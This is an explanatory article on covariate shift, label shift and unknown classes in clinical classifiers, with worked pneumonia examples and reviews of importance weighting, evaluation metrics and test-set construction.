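# Covariate shift, label shift and open-set recognition in clinical machine-learning models

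## The clinical classifier, its two populations and the measures used to judge it

A clinical classifier is a statistical model that uses patient data, such as an X-ray image or blood results, to estimate which of a fixed list of conditions a patient has. Developers fit it to the records of past patients whom doctors have already diagnosed. Hospitals then run it on new patients, often in another place and some years later. The new patients may differ from the old ones in their mix of inputs (covariate shift) or in how often each diagnosis occurs (label shift). Some may also have a condition that isn't on the model's list, which is the problem that open-set recognition addresses.

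A model's development population is the patients whose data were used to train and first validate it. Its deployment population is the patients on whom a hospital later uses it, or whom a test set represents. Dataset shift is any difference between the two populations in the joint distribution of inputs and labels, meaning how often each combination of patient data and diagnosis occurs. For example, ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, was developed on data from 5,909 patients recruited between 1999 and 2012. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) evaluate it on 894 women recruited between 2015 and 2019. Testing a model on patients from another time or place, as they do, is called external validation. Internal validation uses further patients from the development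 population, so it cannot reveal a shift.

### A pneumonia model at baseline

Take a model that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays. In its development population 10% of patients have the disease. The model gives each image a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alert when the score passes a cut-off, the decision threshold. Among 1,000 patients the results are these:

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
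|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| No alert | 10 | 810 | 820 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with pneumonia who get an alert, here 90 of 100, or 90%. Specificity is the share of patients without pneumonia who get no alert, here 810 of 900, also 90%. The positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct. It is only 50%, because patients without pneumonia outnumber patients with it nine to one, and the 10% of them who trigger an alert produce 90 false alerts, as many as the correct ones. The negative predictive value is the share of "no alert" results that are correct, here 810 of 820, or 98.8%. Accuracy, the share of all patients classified correctly, is 90%, but a program that never raised an alert would reach the same figure.

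Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the true diagnosis, which is unknown at the moment of prediction. Van Calster and colleagues call the predictive values more clinically relevant because they are conditional on the model's output, which the doctor has. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* advises readers to expect the predictive values to change with disease prevalence, but to treat sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve* states that this stability requires disease status to be the only thing that affects the test result.

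### Thresholds, ranking and calibration

Raising the threshold reduces false alerts but misses more cases. Van Calster and colleagues argue that the threshold should be chosen on medical grounds, not by maximising a statistical index. A common choice for ADNEX is 10%, which means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each malignant tumour treated properly. At that threshold, the model flagged 414 of the 434 malignant tumours and 164 of the 460 benign ones in the validation study.

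The same reasoning gives net benefit, which is the proportion of true positives minus the proportion of false positives, with each false positive weighted by its harm relative to the benefit of a true one. If doctors would accept nine needless work-ups to find one case of pneumonia, the weight is 1/9. The pneumonia model then has a net benefit of 0.09 − 0.09/9 = 0.08. Alerting on every patient has a net benefit of 0.10 − 0.90/9 = 0, and alerting on none also has a net benefit of 0.

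Two further measures use the scores themselves. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random patient with the disease scores higher than a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 means the scores do not separate the groups, and 1 means they separate them perfectly. The AUROC depends only on how the scores rank patients. Dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave it unchanged, although no woman would then reach the threshold for advanced surgery.

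A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so about 30% of patients who receive a score of 30% should have the disease. Formally, if f(X) is the score and Y is 1 when the disease is present and 0 otherwise, calibration means that E[Y | f(X) = a] = a for every score a that the model produces. A model can rank patients well and still be poorly calibrated. In the validation study, ADNEX had an AUROC of 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

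### Two ways to write the same distribution

Write X for the input, here the image, and Y for the diagnosis. Their joint distribution splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

In the first product, P(X) describes how common each kind of image is, and P(Y|X) is the chance of pneumonia for a patient with a given image. In the second, P(Y) is the frequency of each diagnosis, and P(X|Y) describes what the images of patients with a given diagnosis look like. Both products hold for any population, and both are useful here because covariate shift is simple to describe with the first and label shift with the second.

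| Change | What changes | What stays fixed | What usually moves as a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(X) | P(Y∣X) | P(Y) and P(X∣Y) |
| Label shift | P(Y) | P(X∣Y) | P(X) and P(Y∣X) |
| Arrival of unknown classes | The list of diagnoses that occur | In the cleanest case, P(X∣Y) within each known class | P(X), and the share of each known class |
| Concept shift | P(Y∣X) | P(X), on the strict definition | P(Y) and P(X∣Y) |

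The last column can be confusing, so here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a hospital sorts its films crudely into hazy and clear. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have hazy films, and 80 of these (40%) have pneumonia. The other 800 have clear films, and 20 of them (2.5%) have pneumonia. In total, 100 patients have pneumonia, which is the usual 10%.

In covariate shift, the number of hazy films might double to 400 while the chance of pneumonia for each type of film stays the same. Pneumonia then rises to 175 cases, 160 with hazy films and 15 without, and a hazy film still means a 40% chance of disease. In label shift, the same 175 cases might come from an outbreak that doesn't change how films look in patients with or without pneumonia. Films are then hazy for 140 of the 175 patients with pneumonia (80%) and 110 of the 825 without it, so the chance of pneumonia given a hazy film rises to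 140 in 250, or 56%. A model calibrated on the old data would still estimate this chance correctly under covariate shift but underestimate it under label shift. The pneumonia rate is the same in both hospitals, so a changed disease rate does not by itself identify the kind of shift.

Unknown classes fit neither product neatly, because some patients have a diagnosis that was not on the list during training. The records may not show that diagnosis either. Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026) note in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* that COVID-19 had no code of its own in ICD-10, the international list of diagnosis codes, until April 2020, and that hospitals recorded earlier cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress syndrome. A two-class pneumonia model must assign such a patient to one of its classes unless its developers have given it a way to reject cases.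 Butler and colleagues also warn that pure shifts are the exception in healthcare, where several parts of the distribution tend to change together.

### Does the disease produce the input, or the input the label?

Whether a given split is likely to stay stable depends on the causal relationship between the image and the label. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, offer a simple test of whether editing the image on a computer before anyone labels it could change the label. If it could, the image causes the label and the prediction task is causal. If not, the disease lies behind both the image and the label, and the task is anticausal, meaning that the model predicts a cause from its effect. The terms come from *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (2012), by Schölkopf and colleagues.

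The same skin photographs can be used for a causal or an anticausal task. Predicting a biopsy result is anticausal because the result does not depend on the photograph's pixels, whereas predicting a dermatologist's verdict of "suspicious", reached by eye, is causal because the verdict depends on what is visible. The pneumonia model's task is anticausal if its labels rest on laboratory confirmation. Labels extracted from radiologists' reports are harder to classify, because the report follows from the image but the radiologist may also have seen the blood tests. Castro and colleagues accept that there may be no single right answer and ask researchers to state which assumption they make.

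The causal direction matters because a cause can become more or less common without any change in how it produces its effects. Pneumonia, for example, is more common in winter but looks the same on a chest X-ray. In an anticausal task, P(Y) can therefore plausibly change while P(X|Y) stays the same. In a causal task, P(Y|X) is more plausibly the stable part.

*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) derives which performance measures should remain stable when the patient population changes. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC depend on how scores are distributed within the diseased group and within the healthy group, so they stay the same when only P(Y) changes. Calibration depends on P(Y|X), so a perfectly calibrated model stays calibrated when only P(X) changes, provided the new inputs fall within the range of the old. Diagnosis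 is typically anticausal (the disease causes the features) and prognosis typically causal (the features cause the outcome), so AUROC should be more stable across populations for diagnostic models than for prognostic ones.

In a registry of cardiovascular models, the variance of the relative change in AUROC between original study and later validation was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic models (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). This is thin support for the theory, because only 16 of the 1,170 validations concerned diagnostic models. The registry had no calibration figures, so the part of the theory about calibration went untested.

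However, reviews of diagnostic models find that sensitivity and specificity do vary with prevalence, a pattern known as the spectrum effect. Wan, Caffo and Vedula (2022), in *A Unified Framework on Generalizability of Clinical Prediction Models*, cite a model for deep vein thrombosis that had lower sensitivity and specificity in primary care than in secondary care, where it originated. They attribute the drop to the difference in prevalence. According to van Amsterdam's result, that difference alone could not have caused it. More likely, patients whom a doctor has already referred differ in how their disease, or its absence, presents, so P(X|Y) changed too.

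### Five shifts in medical imaging

Castro and colleagues go further and separate the image X from the patient's true anatomy Z, which nobody observes directly. That gives them five types of shift:

| Type | Task | What changes | Examples | Nearest general term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shift | Causal | P(Z), the mix of anatomies | Age, sex, diet, genetics | Covariate shift |
| Annotation shift | Causal | P(Y∣X), how people label an image | Labelling policy, annotator experience | Concept shift |
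| Prevalence shift | Anticausal | P(Y), the frequency of disease | Baseline prevalence, balance of cases and controls | Label shift |
| Manifestation shift | Anticausal | P(Z∣Y), how disease appears in the body | Different anatomical signs of the same disease | Conditional shift |
| Acquisition shift | Either | P(X∣Z), how the machine records the body | Scanner, resolution, contrast, protocol | Domain shift |

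The extra variable distinguishes a change in patients from a change in equipment. These changes can look alike in the image data but need different repairs. For example, the *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care and suddenly deteriorated after the hospital switched its data management software from CareVue to MetaVision. The new system recorded the same measurements slightly differently, and researchers repaired the model by modifying its inputs.

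Their supplement also describes neural networks for detecting pneumonia on chest X-rays that failed to generalise to hospitals with other pneumonia rates, even after training on pooled data from several sites. The recommended remedy for a change in disease rates is to recalibrate the model, and to retrain it if that is not enough. Recalibration would have done little for the intensive-care model, because its inputs were scrambled, just as reformatting the X-rays would not have corrected for a different pneumonia rate.

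### Names that clash

Other papers use these terms differently. *Probabilistic Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Chen, Joshi and colleagues, 2021) uses "label shift" for a change in P(Y|X), which the table above calls concept shift. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses "semantic (label) shift" mainly for the appearance of new classes. Wan and colleagues call a change in disease frequency "prior probability shift". They also don't require anything to stay fixed, so their covariate shift is any change in P(X), whatever happens to P(Y|X). This definition suits messy data, but it no longer guarantees that the old relation between image and diagnosis still holds, which is what makes covariate shift useful to identify.

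Papers disagree about how to classify the shift caused by a new scanner. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) counts scanner differences as covariate shift. Butler and colleagues use different imaging equipment as their example of a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) preserved, and Castro and colleagues give it a separate category. The separate category seems safest. Calling it covariate shift assumes that the same pattern of pixels carries the same chance of pneumonia on both machines, and a machine that renders healthy lung slightly greyer breaks that assumption. Butler and colleagues illustrate the problem with a fictional sepsis model that fails at a hospital with different monitors. The investigators try importance weighting, a standard correction for covariate shift, but it barely helps because they needed to calibrate the measurements instead.

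From here on, the terms have the meanings given in the table of four changes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines covariate shift, label shift and concept shift in the same way. Label shift, also called prevalence shift, always means a change in P(Y) with P(X|Y) fixed; the paper's example is the seasonal rise and fall of flu. New diagnoses count as unknown classes, and new scanners or protocols count as acquisition shift. Open-set recognition means classifying patients from the known classes while rejecting those from unknown ones. Out-of-distribution detection is broader and flags any input unlike the training data, whether or not the patient's condition is new.

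## Covariate shift: the mix of inputs changes

The function p_dev(x) describes how common an input x is in the development population, and p_dep(x) describes how common it is in the deployment population. In covariate shift, p_dep(x) differs from p_dev(x) for some inputs, but the chance of each diagnosis given the input, P(Y|X = x), is the same in both populations for every input.

### Why models still fail

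A model that outputs exactly P(Y|X = x) for every film stays calibrated under covariate shift. Its error rate may still rise if harder films become more common, and no model using the same inputs, retrained or not, could do better. In the earlier example, 40% of patients with hazy films had pneumonia, against 2.5% of those with clear films. A model that estimates both probabilities correctly and outputs the more likely diagnosis will always output "no pneumonia". It misdiagnoses 100 patients in 1,000 before the shift and 175 after it.

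Real models only approximate P(Y|X), and the approximation is better for some inputs than for others. One cause is misspecification, which means the developers chose a family of functions that doesn't contain the true relationship. For example, a straight line fitted to a curve is close to it where most of the training patients lie and further from it elsewhere. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) states formally that when the family contains the true function, ordinary training converges on it as the data grow, whatever the mix of inputs, but that otherwise the family's best function for the development population may be a poor one for the deployment population.

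Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline (2021), in *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers*, illustrate covariate shift with a simulation in which patients are older in the deployment population than in the training population. A flexible classifier still predicts well in the deployment population, but a linear one predicts poorly. They therefore reject the common idea that simpler models are safer under dataset shift.

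Convergence takes a lot of data, though. If a model from the right family was trained on only eight films of some unusual kind, its estimate for the next such film is mostly noise. If it was trained on none, it had no data from which to learn P(Y|X) for those films, even if P(Y|X) is stable. Dockès and colleagues give the example of a 2017 competition to predict lung cancer from CT scans. The dataset included only smokers without recent medical problems such as pneumonia, so a winning model might mistake the signs of another disease for cancer.

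### Importance weighting

The standard correction for covariate shift, which Shimodaira proposed in 2000, follows from the definition of expected loss. Let L(f(x), y) be the penalty when the model outputs f(x) and the true diagnosis is y, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected loss in the deployment population is

R_dep = Σ L(f(x), y) · p_dep(x) · P(y|x),

where the sum runs over all inputs and diagnoses (for continuous inputs it becomes an integral). Multiplying and dividing by p_dev(x) gives

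R_dep = Σ [p_dep(x) / p_dev(x)] · L(f(x), y) · p_dev(x) · P(y|x) = E_dev[w(X) · L(f(X), Y)],

with w(x) = p_dep(x) / p_dev(x). This ratio is the importance weight. The final expression is an average over development patients, whose diagnoses are already on record, so the new hospital has to supply only inputs. Developers can use the weighted average to estimate how the existing model will perform, or minimise it to train a new one.

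The derivation uses covariate shift at one point, where P(y|x) has no subscript because it is the same in both populations. If it differed, the weight would also have to include the ratio of the two versions of P(y|x), and estimating that ratio requires diagnoses from the new hospital.

A pneumonia model that uses a chest X-ray and the patient's age might have an error rate of 5% for patients under 65 and 20% for older patients (these figures are invented). The share of patients under 65 then falls from 70% to 30%, while the kinds of X-rays within each age group stay the same.

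| | Under 65 | 65 and over | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share in development | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Share in deployment | 30% | 70% | 100% |
| Importance weight | 0.43 | 2.33 | |
| Errors in 1,000 development patients | 35 | 60 | 95 |
| The same errors after weighting | 15 | 140 | 155 |

The error rate rises from 9.5% to 15.5%, although the model is as accurate as before for any given patient. The weighted count predicts the new rate using only the old data.

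That prediction is less certain than one based on 1,000 patients from the new hospital, because it leans heavily on 300 older ones. The usual measure of the loss is the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²,

where w_i is the weight of patient i. It comes from comparing variances. If every outcome has the same variance σ², a weighted average has variance σ² Σ w_i² / (Σ w_i)², and a plain average of n_eff patients has the same variance. Here the weights sum to 1,000 and their squares to about 1,762, so the 1,000 cases carry the information of about 568. The 95% margin around the 15.5% estimate widens from roughly 2.2 percentage points either side to 3.0.

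Prevalence also changes if the age groups have different rates of disease. Suppose 4% of younger patients and 24% of older ones have pneumonia. Overall prevalence is then 10% in development and 18% in deployment. Label shift would require the patients within each diagnosis to look the same as before, but here the share of older people rises from 72% to 93% among patients with pneumonia and from 25% to 65% among those without it. If the hospital mistook the change for label shift and scaled up everyone's odds of disease to match the new prevalence, it would give younger patients an average risk of about 7.6%, when their true risk is still 4%.

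### Overlap between the two populations

Dividing by p_dev(x) makes sense only if p_dev(x) is above zero wherever p_dep(x) is. Dockès and colleagues describe a heart-failure dataset that contains only men. No weights can make it resemble the general population, because it includes no women whose weight could be increased.

Thin overlap is nearly as bad. If only 3% of the development patients in the age example had been 65 or over, each of them would need a weight of about 23, and the 1,000 cases would provide only as much information as about 61. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) rules out such situations by assuming that the weights never exceed a fixed limit.

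With two age groups the weights are simple fractions, but nobody can count how often a particular X-ray image occurs. Analysts commonly pool the inputs from both hospitals and train a second classifier to tell which hospital each came from. If π(x) is its estimated probability that input x came from the deployment population, then

w(x) = [π(x) / (1 − π(x))] · (n_dev / n_dep),

where n_dev and n_dep are the numbers of inputs from each side. The formula also exposes a lack of overlap. When the classifier can tell the hospitals apart with near certainty, π(x) is close to 0 or 1 for almost every film, and the weights are either negligible or enormous.

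*Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses such a classifier to find the inputs that both populations share, and splits a fall in performance into three parts. Part of the fall may come from shared inputs that were always hard and are now more frequent, and reweighting the old data may be enough for those. Part may come from a change in P(Y|X) on the shared inputs, which may call for new labels or additional variables. The rest comes from inputs that were rare or absent in development, and the remedy is to collect more of them.

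Labels can also be missing, because hospitals often confirm a diagnosis only in patients whom a doctor chose to test. The error rate measured during development then describes only that selected group. Ulichney and Coston correct for this by dividing the importance weight by the chance that a patient with those inputs gets tested. If doctors test one in four patients with a certain kind of film, each tested patient counts as four. The correction assumes that the decision to test depends only on recorded inputs. In experiments on eICU, a database of electronic health records, their estimator tracked the true loss more closely than methods that dealt with only covariate shift or only missing labels.

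### Hard cases

Whether a change counts as covariate shift depends on which inputs the model receives as well as on the patients. Suppose that, among patients with hazy films at two hospitals, 60% of smokers and 30% of non-smokers have pneumonia. If a third of these patients smoke at the first hospital and two thirds smoke at the second, 40% have pneumonia at the first and 50% at the second. A model that receives only the film therefore faces concept shift. If the developers add smoking status to the inputs, the hospitals differ only by covariate shift, because the rates for smokers and non-smokers are the same at both.

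Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, trained a model to predict income in California and applied it in Puerto Rico, where its accuracy was 10.3 percentage points lower. Adding a census variable for how well a person speaks English cut the gap to 2.1 points.

**A changed age mix** is a textbook covariate shift only if age is among the inputs or the film already contains all the information that age provides about pneumonia. With an image-only model, older patients may have pneumonia more often than younger patients with an identical film, in which case age has the same effect as smoking in the example above.

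A new scanner that renders healthy lung greyer changes what a given pattern of pixels means, as discussed under acquisition shift. If the new scanner's images instead look like nothing in the old archive, data alone cannot show whether P(Y|X) has stayed the same, as the definition of covariate shift requires. No development patient had such an image, so there is no old value of P(Y|X) to compare with the new one.

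Unrecorded settings on the same machine also matter. Dockès and colleagues simulate estimating a tumour's volume from a CT scan whose brightness depends on the volume and the dose of contrast agent. If researchers discard noisy scans, they select on the image itself, which causes covariate shift. But if their dataset happens to contain few patients who received a low dose, the relation between brightness and volume is different in the wider population. A scan of the same brightness there tends to mean a larger tumour, because less of the brightness comes from the agent.

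Inputs can shift when clinicians change what they record. If doctors order a blood test only for patients who look very ill, the presence of a result in the record is itself informative. It stops being informative once the hospital orders the test for everyone. *DeepJoint* (2022) classes such changes as a mixture of covariate and concept shift. In a follow-up, *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025), models that used features of the pattern of measurements performed best on a random split of the data but deteriorated when that pattern changed.

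Apparent covariate shift can be an artefact of how data were extracted. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) examines a readmission model transferred between hospitals. In a subgroup that made up 41.8% of the new data, accuracy dropped by 15.4%, which a statistical test attributed to covariate shift. However, the hospitals had extracted one variable, patients' encounters, in different ways. After the researchers corrected the extraction, the test no longer found a significant effect.

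### The definition used in imaging

Image-recognition researchers often use "covariate shift" for images that show the same classes but look different. In *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition*, Wang, Vaze and Han (2024) give the statistical definition and test for covariate shift with two variants of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. ImageNet-C corrupts the photographs with effects such as blur and noise, and ImageNet-R replaces them with renditions such as paintings and cartoons. Wang, Vaze and Han contrast covariate shift with semantic shift, in which new classes appear.

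The two usages agree fairly well for everyday photographs. People label these images by looking at them, and a painting of a dog is still a dog. In medicine they come apart more often:

| Change at the new hospital | Statistical definition | Imaging usage |
|---|---|---|
| More elderly patients, familiar kinds of film, age among the inputs | Covariate shift | No change in appearance, so not covered |
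| Blurred films | Covariate shift if the old hospital also had some and they carried the same chance of disease | Covariate shift |
| A scanner that makes healthy lung look greyer | Not covariate shift, because P(Y∣X) changes | Covariate shift |
| An outbreak of pneumonia, with films typical of each diagnosis | Label shift | Neither a new appearance nor a new class |

The row on the greyer scanner is the most likely to cause harm, because someone who reads "covariate shift" there may try importance weighting, as the investigators did in Butler and colleagues' fictional sepsis case.

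### Does P(Y|X) stay fixed in clinical data?

Critics of the covariate shift assumption say that it seldom holds outside simulations. Liu and colleagues examined 169 pairs of populations between which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. In 87.2% of the pairs, changes in P(Y|X) accounted for more than half of the loss. The data are tables, mostly from the US census, and the suggested reason is that tables leave out relevant variables. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* reports the same pattern across 7,650 pairs, but it uses some of the same census tasks, so the two results are only partly independent.

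None of those pairs involves patients, but tabular medical data have the same weakness. Wan and colleagues list measurement error and unmeasured predictors among the conventional explanations for clinical models that fail to generalise, and either can alter P(Y|X) for the inputs the model receives. In *Diagnosing failures of fairness transfer across distribution shift in real-world medical settings* (2022), Schrouff, Harris and colleagues applied conditional independence tests to two medical applications and found shifts more complex than the literature often assumes.

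Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, studied patients at six centres who had surgery for colorectal cancer that had spread to the liver. Among those who had surgery alone, average five-year survival without recurrence ranged from 22% to 62% between centres. A model trained at Johns Hopkins predicted risk to within 0.10 on average in Rotterdam and Yokohama, but was off by nearly 0.35 in Graz. The researchers expect both P(X) and P(Y|X) to differ between centres, since standards of care differ and the records lack factors such as tumour genetics, but the comparison doesn't separate the two effects.

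The assumption that P(Y|X) stays stable is easier to defend for images, where the input holds most of what the label depends on. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) analyses models that detect tumour tissue in microscope images from five hospitals and attributes most of the loss in accuracy between hospitals to changes in P(X). Pathologists produced the labels from the images, which makes a stable P(Y|X) more likely. The result is therefore weaker evidence about a pneumonia model whose labels come from the laboratory.

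Tabular clinical data also provide a counterexample. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) applies a readmission model trained on a hospital's general patients to patients with heart failure. Accuracy falls from 70% to 53%, mainly because of covariate shift. The records came from a single hospital, so both groups at least shared a recording system. Liu and colleagues got a similar result when they created a shift within California by reversing the proportions of younger and older people. Accuracy fell by 11.2 points, and none of the drop came from a change in P(Y|X).

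The assumption is most believable when the populations share a site and differ in ways the records capture. Ulichney and Coston note that it cannot be tested directly without diagnoses from the deployment population.

### Does reweighting help?

In theory, reweighting helps mainly when the model is misspecified, and the clearest biomedical demonstration is consistent with this. Dockès and colleagues trained models to predict who smokes using 90,000 participants in UK Biobank, a large British health study, and tested them on 9,000 people with a different age distribution. Reweighting improved a linear model but worsened gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many decision trees. The flexible model had already learned roughly the right relationship at all ages, so the weights only added variance.

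The benefit of weighting may disappear for neural networks. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) points out that these networks can often fit every training case perfectly. A case with no remaining error adds almost nothing to the loss, whatever its weight. In small experiments, *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) finds that weighting affects a network's predictions early in training, but the effect then fades. Regularisation, a penalty that stops the network from fitting the data too closely, restores part of the effect. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) notes that most theory for flexible models assumes they can represent the true function, so the misspecified case, where they cannot, remains poorly studied.

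Reweighting doesn't always help, even with simple models. McGaughey, Walters and Goldman (2016), in *Understanding covariate shift in model performance*, reweighted logistic regression on six sets of drug-assay data and found no advantage in any of them. On the one public dataset, accuracy was 82.95% with weights and 82.73% without. They had found that a classifier could separate the training compounds from the new ones, with 90% accuracy on the public data, and took this as a sign that the data suited the method. It is also a sign that the two groups of compounds overlap little, which may partly explain why reweighting made so little difference.

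Whether weighting helps also depends on the size of the shift. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) simulates small, moderate and large covariate shifts. Weighting reduced error under the largest shift but only added noise under the smallest. However, large shifts sharply reduce the effective sample size, which makes the weighted estimates less stable.

One compromise is to raise each weight to a power between 0 and 1. In the age example, a power of one half changes the weights to 0.65 and 1.53. The effective sample size rises from 568 to 840, but the estimated error rate is 12.5%, halfway between the old figure and the correct one. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) argues that choosing a single power ignores the uncertainty about how much correction is right, and proposes averaging over models instead.

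Weighting by inputs cannot correct for a change in P(Y|X). *More Generalizable Models For Sepsis Detection Under Covariate Shift* (2021) checks this by building two test sets with identical inputs and altering the relation between inputs and outcome in one of them. Weighting didn't recover the lost performance. On real data with concept shift, *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) finds that weighting recovers at most 15% of the lost performance and sometimes reduces it further, though small samples are probably part of the reason.

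Bertsimas and colleagues had more success with a modest version, in which they grouped patients into eight bands of predicted risk and weighted the bands to match the results of a meta-analysis. Average calibration at other hospitals improved for seven of the ten training cohorts, while the ranking of patients barely changed. Also multiplying by a full density ratio for the covariates tended to do worse, probably because the published summaries gave only noisy information about the wider population. The researchers call the band weights a correction for concept shift, but predicted risk is computed from the inputs, so the weights in effect adjust for one well-chosen summary of P(X).

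### Reweighting in replication projects

The largest test of the assumption comes from social science. In *Beyond reweighting*, Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2025) used 680 studies from two projects in which many laboratories repeated the same experiments. The studies covered 25 hypotheses at 65 sites. For each pair of sites, they predicted the second site's result from the first site's full data and the second site's covariates, such as age, gender and education. They then checked how often a 95% prediction interval contained the actual result.

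Intervals that ignored the differences between sites failed too often to contain the value they were meant to cover. Intervals that adjusted for the covariates also failed too often, and sometimes did worse, because the adjustment made analysts too confident about the differences that remained. This happened even though the laboratories followed a common protocol, which hospitals rarely do.

Jin and colleagues still find the measured covariate shift useful. They observe that, on a standardised scale, the change in outcomes given the covariates is usually smaller than the change in the covariates. They attribute this to many small chance differences in recruitment affecting recorded and unrecorded characteristics to a similar degree. An analyst can therefore reweight first and then widen the interval in proportion to the covariate shift. Intervals built this way reached 95% coverage in most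 cases and were much narrower than worst-case bounds.

The studies measured average effects in psychology experiments, so applying the rule to individual diagnoses would be a large extrapolation. The rule also depends on the differences between sites being mostly accidental. In a third dataset, whose organisers had deliberately picked diverse populations, the bound still held but was looser than necessary, perhaps because they had diversified the characteristics they could observe. The reverse case, in which sites differ mainly in characteristics that weren't measured, is more dangerous. Two hospitals can match closely on age and sex but differ in an unrecorded factor such as smoking, and the small measured shift would then give false reassurance.

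## Testing a model under covariate shift

Researchers can build a test set with a covariate shift by resampling on a recorded attribute such as age or scanner, holding out a hospital, splitting the records by date, or corrupting the inputs. None of these methods guarantees that P(Y|X) stays fixed, and each introduces other changes.

### What a sound model should do

Under pure covariate shift, a sound model stays calibrated, but its sensitivity and specificity can still change. In the earlier example, hazy films rose from 200 to 400 per 1,000, and 40% of patients with hazy films still had pneumonia. A rule that raises an alert for every hazy film would catch 80 of 100 cases before the shift and 160 of 175 after it, so its sensitivity would rise from 80% to 91%. Its specificity would fall from 87% (780 of 900) to 71% (585 of 825). Its AUROC would change little, from 0.83 to 0.81.

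Under covariate shift, the relationship between inputs and diagnosis stays the same, so a hazy film is as likely to indicate disease as it was before. Sensitivity and specificity at the fixed threshold still matter because they determine how many cases the hospital misses and how many false alerts it handles. But a change in either doesn't show that the model's predictions have become less reliable. Poor calibration, or more errors among patients with the same inputs as before, is better evidence of that.

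### Resampling on one recorded attribute

The most controlled method starts from a single archive and changes the proportions of one attribute. A researcher might keep only the women, or count every film from an old scanner ten times. Using one archive removes many of the usual differences between hospitals. As with a changed age mix, P(Y|X) may change if the model doesn't receive the attribute as an input. Changing one attribute can also change others. A set of older patients will contain more bedside films, for example, so a fall in performance may not be due to age.

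Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, built several such sets from 130,486 retinal photographs of 31,805 patients. Their model graded diabetic retinopathy, which is retinal damage caused by diabetes. They compared the full archive with subsets containing only women, only one ethnic group, only patients with other eye diseases, or only images of merely adequate quality. The table shows how well the model detected retinopathy severe enough for referral.

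| Test images | Number | Accuracy | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26,150 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Women | 15,641 | 0.94 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Men | 10,501 | 0.93 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Excellent quality | 4,884 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| Adequate quality | 10,547 | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| No other eye disease | 23,595 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Other eye disease | 2,555 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
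| Indian patients | 1,212 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.96 |
| White patients | 2,977 | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Native American patients | 261 | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.96 |

Sensitivity ranged from 0.50 to 0.79 across ethnic groups. The lowest figure comes from only 261 images, most of them without referable disease, so the 0.54 for white patients is stronger evidence of low sensitivity.

Restricting the archive also changed the disease prevalence, and Koch and colleagues describe no step to balance it. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by the shares of diseased and healthy images, so each row implies a prevalence of (specificity − accuracy) / (specificity − sensitivity). For patients with other eye diseases, this gives (0.96 − 0.90) / (0.96 − 0.82), or roughly 40%, compared with about 10% for everyone else. At a prevalence of 10%, accuracy on these patients would have been about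 0.95, no lower than on everyone else, so the apparent loss of accuracy came from the difference in prevalence.

The study mainly aimed to detect shifts without using diagnoses. The best method trained a second network to tell images in the full archive from images in the subset. With a sample of 1,000 images, it always detected the changes in image quality and in other eye diseases. It needed 30,000 training images to detect the all-female subset 79% of the time. Ease of detection did not reliably indicate harm, since the change in image quality was easy to detect but sensitivity was almost the same for adequate and excellent images.

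### Holding prevalence fixed

Researchers can equalize the disease rate in two test sets by discarding diseased or healthy patients at random. This makes accuracy and predictive values comparable between the sets. It does not change sensitivity, specificity or AUROC, apart from sampling noise, because random removal within a class leaves P(X|Y) unchanged.

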